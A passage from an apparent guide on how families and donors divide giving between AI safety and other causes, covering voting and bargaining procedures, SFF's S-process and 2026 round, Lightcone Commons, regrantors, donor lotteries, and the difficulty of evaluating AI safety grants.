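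She recommends a time limit and a fallback. One foundation agreed that its chair would decide if the members could not, then spent a day trying to agree on which programme to cut. One member held out, so the chair decided, and the dissenter accepted the outcome because the discussion had been fair. The fallback also affects the discussion, because members who doubt AI safety can wait for the deadline if they know the chair shares their doubts.

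A majority can fund a speculative cause over one person's objection, but it can also reject the cause every year. Votes can also do lasting damage. A family foundation in Texas argued for months about whether spouses could join the board, then voted narrowly against it. The losing side took the result as a personal rejection, and the quarrel spread beyond the boardroom. Stephanie Ellis-Smith, who advises wealthy families, said in the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Looking Ahead* (2026) that opening up a board may mean loosening the bylaws to admit in-laws and younger relatives. Majority voting can't settle a disagreement between a couple, because the vote would be tied.

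When one person decides, the choice of cause depends on that person's opinion, though they may listen to others. Mollie Van Horn runs her family's donor-advised fund, the Tawingo Fund, whose money came from her father. In a podcast by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she says she asked him several times for a small pot of her own. He refused, but promised to support proposals that didn't fully convince him, because he trusted her work. An AI safety grant could be approved on those terms even if the person with the final say had doubts.

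If each relative controls an equal share of the money, nobody needs permission to give. Families can also combine a common pot with personal shares. Mary Jovanovich, who advises donors at DAFgiving360, says in the same podcast that many foundations open donor-advised funds for this purpose. The drawback of personal shares is that relatives may stop checking one another's choices.

Suppose five relatives each judge a speculative grant independently. Each has a 30% chance of judging it good if it is good, and a 10% chance if it would do harm. Anyone who judges it good gives it all the money they control. In the last row, the family votes on half the budget and divides the other half equally.

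| Procedure | Good grant: chance of any money | Good grant: average share of budget | Harmful grant: chance of any money | Harmful grant: average share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 16% | 16% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One decider | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Equal personal shares | 83% | 30% | 41% | 10% |
| Common pot plus shares | 83% | 23% | 41% | 5% |

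On average, the good grant receives the same amount whether each relative controls an equal share of the money or one person decides. With equal shares it nearly always receives something, whereas a single decider gives it everything or nothing. But equal shares also make it fairly likely that at least one relative will fund something harmful. Requiring consensus almost always prevents harmful grants here, but it also blocks nearly all speculative ones.

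Relatives read the same articles and persuade one another, so their judgments aren't independent and they are often right or wrong together. If they always agreed, every procedure would give the same result as one person deciding alone.

The best choice depends partly on why the doubter objects. Someone who thinks AI safety research is a waste of money can usually tolerate a relative spending a personal share on it, but someone who thinks it speeds up a dangerous technology has a reason to want a veto, because they expect even a small grant to do harm.

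A family that can't resolve a factual dispute can also ask someone both sides trust to settle it. In one of Shulman's examples, the younger generation of a foundation wanted to put money into a new pooled fund and the older generation was wary. The board asked its executive director to decide. She investigated with two people from each generation, found unanswered questions, and recommended reconsidering the fund in the next round. Both generations were satisfied, although the younger one had to wait.

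### A trade between two spouses

A couple who disagree about AI and poverty may do better with a cause that is neither partner's favourite. For example, Ana and Ben might each score how much good a dollar does in each field. Ana rates AI work 10, biosecurity 7 and poverty 2, while Ben rates poverty 10, biosecurity 7 and AI work 2.

| Use of the money | Value per dollar to Ana | Value per dollar to Ben |
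|---|---|---|
| All to AI work | 10 | 2 |
| All to poverty | 2 | 10 |
| Half to each favourite | 6 | 6 |
| All to biosecurity | 7 | 7 |

If they split the money evenly between their favourites, each gets an average score of 6, because half goes to something they value at only 2. If they give everything to biosecurity, each gets 7. By each person's values, $10,000 for biosecurity does as much good as about $11,700 split evenly. As in Nash's bargain, their scores can be in different units.

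The trade works only if both of them rate the second choice highly. A local museum that each scores at 4 would be easy to agree on but would leave both worse off than the split. Shulman describes this problem with consensus, and a couple can check for it by comparing any compromise with what each would get from dividing the money.

A deal is harder to reach, but sometimes still possible, when the partners are not equally enthusiastic about biosecurity. If Ben scores it at 5.5, giving it everything leaves him worse off than the split. Giving 85% to biosecurity and 15% to poverty, however, is worth about 6.2 to each of them. If his score falls to 5, no mixture of the three causes leaves both better off than the split.

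The trade also depends on who controls the money. If Ana decides alone, she can get 10 per dollar by giving everything to AI work, and has no selfish reason to accept 7. She gains from giving everything to biosecurity only if she controls less than 62.5% of the budget. Suppose she controls 70%. If they each fund their own favourite, she gets 7.6 and Ben gets 4.4. Giving 70% to biosecurity and 30% to AI work would raise these to 7.9 and 5.5, so both still gain from a deal, but she ends up with more than he does. If husbands often have more influence over joint giving, as the Gallup data suggest, many real couples probably start with similarly unequal control.

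Outright opposition makes a shared cause more valuable. Andreoni and colleagues use the example of a Republican married to a Democrat. Each gift to one party pleases one spouse and upsets the other equally, so in the extreme case the couple give nothing to either. Suppose Ben thinks AI safety grants make a catastrophe more likely, and scores them at −6. The split is worth only 2 to him, while biosecurity is still worth 7. Ana gains one point from the trade and Ben gains five, so she could reasonably ask for something in return.

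All of this treats the scores as fixed, which makes sense when the spouses have different values. If they mainly disagree about facts, such as whether AI safety research works, each should also ask why the other, an intelligent person they trust, disagrees. If both gave the other's judgement as much weight as their own, each would score AI and poverty at 6 and biosecurity at 7, so they would agree on biosecurity without a trade. Either way, they should compare scores again each year, because one new piece of evidence could end the agreement.

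### Three families who publish

A few families have published how they divide their giving between AI risk and other causes, or among causes about as hard to compare. They aren't typical. The average American household gives 1% to 2% of its income to charity, according to Andreoni and colleagues, and seldom explains its choices online. Couples who argued and gave up, or who never raised the subject, leave no public record.

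Gordon Irlam runs a small family foundation that covers both global health and long-term AI risk, according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy. Acting much like a sole decision-maker, he makes rough estimates of how much good a dollar does in many causes and bases nearly all of the foundation's giving on them. By 2014, work on hostile AI was at the top of his list. A foundation run this way can fund a speculative cause without having to persuade a whole board, but its giving depends on one person's guesses.

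Zach Freitas-Groff and his husband, Lucas, set up a donor-advised fund when they married. Freitas-Groff writes in *Donor-Advised Fund* that they expected to save most of their charitable money and give it later, but planned to donate about 1% of their projected lifetime earnings each year. Over a 40-year career, 1% of lifetime earnings equals 40% of an average year's income.

Their first grants, in late 2020, went to a voter participation fund and three animal charities, and none was for AI. In *Donation-Splitting*, Freitas-Groff says he generally thinks a donor should give everything to the single best option, then explains why the couple didn't. He was on the board of one of the animal charities, and Lucas was on the board of a donor society at another, so they supported both. They gave to the third because they thought it the best opportunity in a normal year and wanted to be reliable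 donors. The rest went to voter participation, because two elections were about to decide control of the US Senate. In effect, each spouse had one personal choice, and they allocated the remaining money together.

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple active in effective altruism, have the most detailed record of their giving. Kaufman's *Donations* lists their gifts since 2003. They have pledged 30% of their income, but from 2014 they gave about half, and in 2025 they gave 81%. The table groups the gifts they count towards their total and shows gifts to candidates separately, because the couple exclude those from the total.

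| Year | Counted gifts | Share of income | Global poverty | Effective altruism groups and funds | Policy and AI groups | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $36,006 | 37% | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 2014 | $128,556 | 50% | 53% | 47% | 0% | $0 |
| 2021 | $400,000 | 51% | 50% | 50% | 0% | $0 |
| 2022 | $183,000 | 50% | 34% | 66% | 0% | $2,580 |
| 2023 | $74,000 | 48% | 47% | 0% | 53% | $0 |
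| 2024 | $80,100 | 52% | 20% | 0% | 80% | $0 |
| 2025 | $142,484 | 81% | 7% | 0% | 93% | $29,200 |

From 2015 to 2021, the couple divided their counted gifts almost exactly in half each year between global poverty and the growth of effective altruism. In 2015, 2017 and 2021 the halves matched to the dollar. They seem to have followed a rule, although the list doesn't show whether each spouse preferred a different cause. They abandoned the even split in 2022. In 2025 they gave only $10,543 to global poverty, through GiveWell, and most of the rest to groups working on AI policy and security.

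The couple gave far less in 2025, when they donated 81% of their income, than in 2021, when they donated 51%, because their income had dropped from $782,000 to $176,400. They drew on savings in 2025 because they thought some opportunities were more urgent and expected other donors to give more within a few years. The total leaves out $61,000 of salary that Kaufman gave up at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

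The couple would have given away 97% of their 2025 income if their gifts to candidates counted. They gave $14,000 each to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener in October 2025, and $1,200 to a candidate for state treasurer in Delaware. In the first three months of 2026 they added $50,059 for the AI Policy Network and $8,200 for candidates, mostly for Manny Rutinel in Colorado.

The list has much more detail on what the couple chose than on how they agreed on it, except for one note about a 2022 donation. They gave to Carrick Flynn, their first political donation since college, because Wise was impressed by his work on preparing for pandemics, a subject they both already thought important. Kaufman adds that they usually prefer funds, whose staff have more time to look for good opportunities, but that campaign finance rules prevent them from giving to candidates that way.

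## Deciding together with other donors

The funds that Kaufman and Wise usually prefer save donors time and let them pool their decisions. Pooling helps because how much a project needs from one donor depends on what the others are about to give, and no donor can solve that problem alone.

### Who pays first?

Suppose a project needs $100,000 and two foundations want to see it funded. Each thinks the money would do 1.5 times as much good there as in its next best use. A foundation that pays gets $150,000 worth of good for $100,000, a gain of $50,000. If the other foundation pays, the first gains the full $150,000 because it keeps its own money. So each does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the other will pay is above one in three.

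If the foundations don't talk and each has a one-in-three chance of paying, the project gets nothing 44% of the time and twice what it needs 11% of the time. If they split the cost, each pays $50,000 and gains $100,000.

According to Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors decide on grants together, donors want to be the last to fund a project, because whatever others pay leaves them more for the causes that only they care about. Investors in a good company have the opposite incentive, because early money buys a larger share of it.

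Good Ventures faced this dilemma with GiveWell's top charities in the mid-2010s. It could afford to fill the charities' funding gaps alone, but then a gift from anyone else would only have saved Good Ventures money. For a time it followed a rule GiveWell called "splitting", paying what it considered its fair share of a gap and leaving the rest to other donors, even if they might not fill it.

The table compares splitting with three other rules, using the example of a charity that needs $10 million. One large donor could pay all of it, and everyone else together gives $3 million.

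| Large donor's rule | Large donor pays | Charity receives | What another $1 from a household adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap is left | $7M | $10M | Nothing |
| Pay half of the gap | $5M | $8M | $1 |
| Match others dollar for dollar, up to $5M | $3M | $6M | $2 |
| Pay $5M only if others give $5M | $0 | $3M | $1, or $5M more if it reaches the target |

The more a rule encourages other donors to give, the less the charity has if they don't. A large donor who pays only part of the cost of malaria nets has to accept that some nets may not be bought even though it still has money. Under the first rule, when a household gives a dollar, the large donor can spend a dollar more on something else. The household's dollar isn't wasted, but the large donor decides what it really pays for.

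### Tallinn's conditional millions

When Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026, his tentative list of funders included Jaan Tallinn, who would give $10 million if others gave another $10 million. According to Manifund, the list also included about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and about $300,000 from two individuals. The contributions other than Tallinn's total roughly $14.3 million, enough to meet his condition.

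Without Moskovitz, the others would have offered about $9.3 million, just short of the target. On these figures, his $5 million secured Tallinn's $10 million, whereas any one of the smaller donors could have dropped out and reduced the total only by their own gift. This assumes that Tallinn would have withheld his money if the round had missed its target. He also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many of the same groups. If he would have given the $10 million there instead, the pledge affected which process handled the money but added little to the field's total funding.

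Tallinn also makes conditional offers to individual charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced matching pledges, which are promises to match outside donations at a set rate, such as 50 cents or three dollars per dollar, up to a limit. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of that year's $34.33 million, and $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Applicants chose whether to accept a pledge instead of a plain grant, and those who did got a better score because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise.

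A matching pledge can double or even quadruple a household's gift, but only if part of the pledge would otherwise go unclaimed. Before giving, the household should ask the charity how much of the pledge is left and how much it expects from other donors. If other donors will claim the whole pledge anyway, a $10,000 gift adds only $10,000.

### The S-process, step by step

Matching determines how donors split the cost of a project, but they also have to agree on which projects to fund. The best-known attempt to organise this in AI safety is the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes an early version with six evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. The 2025 and 2026 rounds each had twelve.

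1. **Applications.** Groups fill in a form that also asks for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people with budgets of their own. A group that gets one is guaranteed a place in the round, and usually has the money within a month of approval.
2. **Evaluators' curves.** For each application, an evaluator states how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. In an early version of the software, three numbers set the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how steeply the value falls in between.
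3. **Discussion.** The evaluators meet several times, argue about the applications on which their curves differ, and revise them.
4. **The funder's curves.** The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
5. **Simulation.** The software hands out imaginary money in small steps, such as $1,000. At each step the funder's curves pick an evaluator, and that evaluator's curves pick an applicant. The applicant now has more money, so its next dollar is worth less to everyone.
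6. **Final choice.** The funder looks at the result, can adjust the amounts, and decides whether to make the grants.

### A round with $300,000

Suppose a funder has two evaluators, Mira and Tom, and $300,000 to divide among three applicants in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each evaluator values each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Mira's values | Tom's values |
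|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Policy group | 7, 4, 1 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Newcomer with an odd idea | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, 1 |

The funder trusts Mira somewhat more than Tom, so the funder's curves give her the first and third steps and him the second. Mira gives $100,000 to the lab, her favourite, and Tom gives $100,000 to the newcomer. In the third step, Mira values a second $100,000 for the lab at 6 and a first $100,000 for the policy group at 7, so she picks the policy group, and each applicant ends up with $100,000.

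A committee that averages the two sets of values reaches a different result. The lab's first two steps score 7.5 and 4.5, the policy group's first step scores 6.5, and the newcomer's first step scores 4. The lab therefore gets $200,000, the policy group gets $100,000, and the newcomer gets nothing.

Averaging also requires Mira and Tom to use the same scale. The S-process doesn't, because it compares Mira's values only with each other, so doubling all of them would leave every grant the same. For a similar reason, the couple bargaining over a disease network didn't need to use the same units.

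Evaluators can still hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. If Tom expects Mira to fund the policy group, he can pretend to like it less and keep his own share for something else. Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate. In an early version, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line by default, from the first dollar to the last useful one. If a group could use $200,000 and already had $100,000, the next dollar would look half as valuable as the first. If the group convinced an evaluator that it could use $400,000, the next dollar would still look three-quarters as valuable at that point, and the group would be more likely to get the second $100,000.

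### One enthusiast is enough

Tom can fund the newcomer although Mira sees no value in the project. Even if she thought it harmful, she could only argue with him, warn the funder and withhold her own share. This is deliberate, because some of the most useful projects in a new field look strange at first.

The danger grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose, as before, that each person has a 30% chance of backing a good speculative grant and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one. If twelve people judge independently, at least one will back the good grant 99% of the time, but at least one will also back the harmful grant 72% of the time. A majority would back the good grant only 4% of the time and would almost never back the harmful one. In a real round, the evaluators discuss their differences, which should remove some mistakes, and the funder can still refuse the grant.

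The 2025 results show that a group's funding can depend on a few evaluators. Principles of Intelligence, a research group then listed as PIBBSS, was due to receive $1,014,000, all but $12,000 from three of the twelve evaluators. The other nine may also have valued the group, since the software gives an evaluator no reason to fund something that others have already funded.

The fund also uses a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the real evaluators' curves. It accounted for about 10% of the money recommended in 2025 and 16% in 2026. In effect, the funders let a committee allocate part of their budget and individuals allocate the rest.

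### The 2026 main round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 had two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Its twelve evaluators worked in three groups, called tracks. The Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The estimates in the table come from the fund's call for applications, and the 2026 results come from Manifund.

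| Who recommended the money | Evaluators in 2026 | 2026 estimate | 2026 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10M–$20M | $13.49M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $31.22M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $8.02M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic mean | – | – | $10.40M | $3.58M |
| Total | 12 | $14M–$28M | $63.13M | $34.33M |

Moskovitz's arrival only partly explains why funding exceeded the estimate. The call for applications named Tallinn as the only funder, and Tallinn's $34.10 million alone was above the top of the estimated range.

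The Freedom Track's result was nearly eight times the top of its estimate, but its half of the money didn't necessarily go to projects about freedom, because evaluators in any track can recommend any application. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund found that evaluators had crossed the boundaries so often that the tracks meant less. That year the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed at freedom, alone or together with fairness, got $11.82 million from all the evaluators combined. The track's large total in 2026 mainly shows that its three evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each evaluator in the Main Track. Either the funders trusted those three much more, or the three saw more good uses for large sums, and the totals alone don't show which.

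Survival and Flourishing Corp runs the process. On 9 September, before the results came out, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company had also declined to handle some of the grants that evaluators recommended. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

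The company set up a panel of nine outside organisations for disputed cases and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company later said its earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, when the panel could only advise.

The panel is meant to reduce the risk of letting one enthusiast decide, by bringing in other opinions on grants that might do harm. But its members may have conflicts of interest. Manifund names four of them, and the fund had recommended money for three of those in 2025: $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $919,000 for FAR AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. Groups that compete for the same money may know a lot about a proposal and also have a reason to want it rejected. The other five members are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their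 interests.

The company published the recommendations on 30 September, just over five months after applications closed. Three days later the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, because of public statements he had made, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders won't pay the rest. By mid-October the fund had cut the round's total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million across 115 grants, and it warns that details may change again.

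The fund still had three smaller rounds to come, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money in each and to announce the results by the end of November. It hadn't published any results by November 1.

### Nine minutes per application

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated applications in four of the fund's rounds, describes the work in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). The fund expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round. In 2026, more than 200 applications remained after the initial filter, which left about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and always spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, but he still felt "starved for time".

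He blames the procedure for part of this. Evaluators had to look at every application several times, often in short sessions, which took time without improving their judgement. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, although better software and AI tools helped. He still favours it overall. He also found far more good projects than the money could cover. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he had already written that evaluators could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

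Twelve evaluators expected to work 30 hours each would spend 360 hours in total, or about one hour for every $175,000 recommended. If they all worked three times as long, it would still be only one hour for about every $58,000. When time is so short, applicants the evaluators already know have an advantage, and a newcomer has only a few minutes to find an evaluator who is enthusiastic about their proposal. Other donors who copy the fund's grants therefore can't assume that someone has examined each one closely.

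### Lightcone Commons and its first round

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the S-process open to more donors. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Funders can study the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money. They can then follow one or more evaluators, bring in their own, or choose projects themselves.

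Two funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one gives $9 million and the other $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project. This removes the reason to wait for the other funder to pay, but creates a reason to give less through the platform. If the larger funder put only $4 million into the round and granted the other $5 million separately, its share of every joint project would fall from 90% to 80%. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but "good enough".

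Evaluators don't have to consider every application. Mowshowitz, who took part in the first round, planned to ignore anything outside his main interests by default. This gives him more time for the applications he understands, but an unusual project may be outside every evaluator's interests.

Lightcone Commons' *Apply* accepts applications from individuals and companies as well as charities, and the form has only four required parts. Evaluators can also recommend groups that haven't applied. Selected "direct grantors" can make urgent grants immediately, and they are repaid from the first funds allocated to those projects in the next round.

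The estimate for first-round grants rose from about $20 million in the launch post to about $45 million by 1 November. The funders had settled the grants by 14 November, less than three months after applications closed on 23 August. The grants included $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. The second round was due to close in mid-December, and the aim is to hold one every month.

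Funders pay a fee of up to 5% on top of their grants. The platform keeps three percentage points and the evaluators get two. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't have to pay the fee on its roughly $2 million, so the evaluators' share of a $45 million round would be at most $860,000, an average of $57,000 for the fifteen evaluators. This buys more of their time than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 30 hours. But each evaluator's fee depends on how much money funders choose to send through them, which rewards being persuasive as well as being right.

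### The Long-Term Future Fund and its closure

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the main option for small donors who wanted a committee to choose grants for them. It began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and mostly supported individuals and young organisations. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of applications, and the median response time was 29 days. It left grants to 52 recipients, worth $1.41 million, out of its public reports at their request.

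The fund's public database shows only $1.2 million in grants for 2025. EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers said this was partly because grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics caused friction within the institution. Making such grants was much of the reason for having a small, flexible fund.

The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers put roughly $2.8 million towards existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million into a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Most of the remaining money thus went through a process that didn't exist when donors gave it. Several of the old managers also work with Lightcone Commons, which limited the donors' loss of control.

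The successor has one full-time head and two part-time advisers instead of a committee. It gives a response time of six to eight weeks but says replies currently take longer. It had published no grants by 1 November, so donors have to judge it by its staff and plans.

### Trusting one person

On Manifund's platform, donors can give to a regrantor, who alone decides where the money goes. A regrantor who knows a project well can fund it within days, because nobody else has to read the application. From January to 1 November 2026, the platform moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of $42,000 each, with about two full-time staff.

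One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which has $500,000 to give, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000. The fund aims to decide within a week, and by late September it had made five grants totaling $140,000.

A regrantor can fund an idea that every committee would reject, but can also make mistakes that a committee would catch. Manifund limits this risk by publishing proposals and grants so that donors and rivals can criticise them. The drawback is that a researcher may not want to describe a security weakness in public, or let their current employer know they plan to leave.

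Longview's pooled funds suit donors who would rather let its professional staff choose the grants. One such fund, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025. Advisory clients who pay for each grant themselves can refuse a grant, but giving this way takes more of their time.

### The case for a donor lottery

A lottery lets small donors act like a large one. Suppose 20 households each put $10,000 into a common pot. The organiser draws one of them at random, and the winner decides which charities get the whole $200,000. Each household has a one in 20 chance of directing 20 times its own gift, so on average it directs

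$200,000 × 1/20 = $10,000,

exactly what it put in.

The gain comes from research. Suppose a household could find grants that do 20% more good by spending 40 hours on the question, and that it values this time at $2,000. For a gift of $10,000 the improvement is also worth $2,000, so the work only breaks even. In the lottery only the winner has to do it, and the improvement is worth $40,000. Before the draw, each household can expect its $10,000 to do as much good as $11,900 given without research:

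(($200,000 × 1.2) − $2,000) × 1/20 = $11,900.

The group also spends 40 hours in total instead of 800.

A donor doesn't need to share the other households' values to take part. If five of the 20 want to fund AI safety and 15 prefer malaria nets, the expected amount for AI safety is $50,000, the same as if everyone gave separately. But AI safety will actually receive either the whole pot or nothing, unless the winner divides it.

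The argument works best when $200,000 is still small compared with what the chosen charities can use. If a project needs only $30,000, the winner will have to find several more to fund. The argument also depends on donors caring only about the expected result. Many people want to know that their own money helped someone this year, and a household in this lottery has a 95% chance of having no say in where the money goes. A couple who enjoy comparing charities together would also give that up unless they won.

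### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Openness | Room for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Slow: six to eight months, apart from Speculation Grants | High: twelve evaluators and ten staff | High: lists grants and the tracks that backed them, but some evaluators are anonymous | High: one evaluator can be enough |
| Lightcone Commons | Medium: under three months | Medium: up to 5% in fees | Medium: funders see the applications and most evaluations | High: one evaluator or funder can be enough |
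| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Fast: 29 days in 2022–23 | Low: managers did the research | Medium: some grants private | Low: managers decided together |
| Manifund regrantor | Fast: days to weeks | Low: the donor only picks a person | High: public proposals and grants | High: one person decides |
| Donor lottery | Slow: a draw, then research | Low: only the winner investigates | Low: depends on the winner | High: the winner decides alone |
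| Longview's pooled funds | Medium: about two organisations a month | Low in time, but a $100,000 minimum | Low: few published figures | Low: staff decide |

When a researcher's salary is about to run out, speed matters most, and a regrantor is usually the best choice. A slower process in which several people have to agree is better for advocacy that could anger lawmakers or research that could help someone build a weapon.

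A household with $10,000 can give through a regrantor, the Transformative AI Fund or a donor lottery. It can also give to a group on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list that has an unclaimed matching pledge. It can't join Lightcone Commons or Longview's funds.

Donors who spread their money over several of these arrangements may get fewer independent opinions than they expect. Habryka helped develop the S-process, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and now heads Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it. Caleb Parikh, another former manager of the fund, advises its successor and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. The successor's head, Lowe Lundin, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI have evaluated for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A family that wants an opinion from outside this group may have to pay for one, for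 example by bringing its own evaluator to Lightcone Commons.

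## Judging the results and the donors

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant, its largest ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The total includes $64 million from GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million nets and help pay to distribute them between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects this to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented.

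That number is a forecast, and nobody can list the people saved. But donors can check most of the steps behind it. Staff can count the nets, surveyors can ask whether children sleep under them, and researchers have already tested the nets in trials. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation held in July, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, praised GiveWell for using household health surveys to look for the effects of nets it had helped pay for. He said much of philanthropy gets little feedback of this kind.

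### Why an AI safety grant is harder to judge

No controlled trial can measure how AI safety research affects existential risk, because there is no second world without the research to compare with ours. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the feared harms may only appear in the future, so funders get little useful feedback on their strategies in the meantime.

Even waiting for the outcome would teach a donor very little. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a large research programme cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% and that it did nothing. A century then passes safely. That was 91% likely if the programme worked and 90% likely if it didn't, so the donor should now be

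0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90) = 50.3%

confident that it worked, up from 50%.

A funder's approach to risk also makes its results harder to judge. Berger says much of Coefficient's work is "hits-based giving", modelled on venture capital, in which perhaps 1% of grants produce nearly all the value. At that rate, a family that makes 20 grants has an 18% chance of funding even one hit, so a long run of disappointments is almost no evidence of poor judgement. Coefficient lists 232 grants for 2025 from its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks, which would give it a 90% chance of at least one hit, though it would still have to recognise which grant that was.

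### What a donor can check

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work delivered | The group finished the paper, test or course it promised | A group can deliver everything and change nothing |
| Use by AI companies or governments | Someone with power found the work useful | They might have done the same without it |
| Later careers | Trainees stayed in the field | Selective courses pick people who would have got there anyway |
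| Forecasts made at the time of the grant | How well the grantmaker predicts results | Easy predictions produce a good record |

The most common measure of a training programme is its alumni's careers. Coefficient Giving cites a report by MATS that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Each MATS cohort has around 100 people, and only 4% to 7% of applicants get in. If a course costs $10 million and 80 of its 100 trainees end up in the field, it seems to cost $125,000 for each person who enters the field. But if 60 of those 80 would have found such a job anyway, the course added only 20 people, at a cost of $500,000 each.

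A funder could measure part of this difference. At those acceptance rates, 100 places attract about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. An evaluator could compare the people who just got in with those who just missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability and ambition. This would show whether the course changed people's careers, but not whether those careers made AI safer.

Influence on governments is harder to trace. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls an organisation that reported a success because someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

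Forecasts are useful because grantmakers can't rewrite them later. Open Philanthropy's staff often attached probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a group would reach a milestone within a year. In 2022 it published the results for 743 predictions, from all its causes. The probabilities were about right overall, but when staff were at least 90% sure, they were right only about three-quarters of the time. Such results measure how well grantmakers predict milestones, but not whether the milestones were worth reaching.

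### Who should do the evaluating?

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* says that staff evaluate the impact of grants afterwards, but the organisation has published little of this work for AI. Donors mostly have only a short claim or a single figure to read. In a 2024 blog post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger credited the organisation's AI grantees with helping to shape the response to ChatGPT. Without them, he thought, "policymakers would have been slower to act". He may be right, but this is a funder's opinion about what would have happened without its own money.

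Outsiders have occasionally tried to evaluate grants themselves. In 2021 the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected and six had disappointed, and he couldn't find enough information on the other six. His review gave donors more information than a list of grants would have, but he alone decided what counted as success, and he had no comparison group.

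In 2026, users of the EA Forum argued about whether funders should leave this job to their own staff. One participant thought in-house analysis was better than independent analysis. Insiders do have an advantage, because grantees tell their funders things they wouldn't publish. The adviser who told the story of the memo replied that nearly every other field prefers independent evaluation, and that AI safety groups too often claim the usual rules don't apply to them. The adviser also said that a grantmaker picks the best available grant, whereas an evaluator measures what difference an organisation made. GiveWell, for example, picks health programmes but relies on specialists to measure their effects.

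The participants also disagreed about how much work this would be for grantees. The adviser thought funders should agree on a few shared indicators, which a group could report on in less than half a day. But the adviser admitted that simple indicators can be weak evidence. For example, keeping someone in a target institution for 24 months proves little unless that person can influence decisions.

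Those who favor independent evaluation have the better argument on large grants. If Coefficient spent 1% of this year's $1 billion for AI safety on evaluation, that $10 million would pay for many studies of the kind MATS could support. Finding evaluators who don't hope for a Coefficient grant themselves would be harder than funding the studies.

### Are there too few grantmakers, or too narrow a search?

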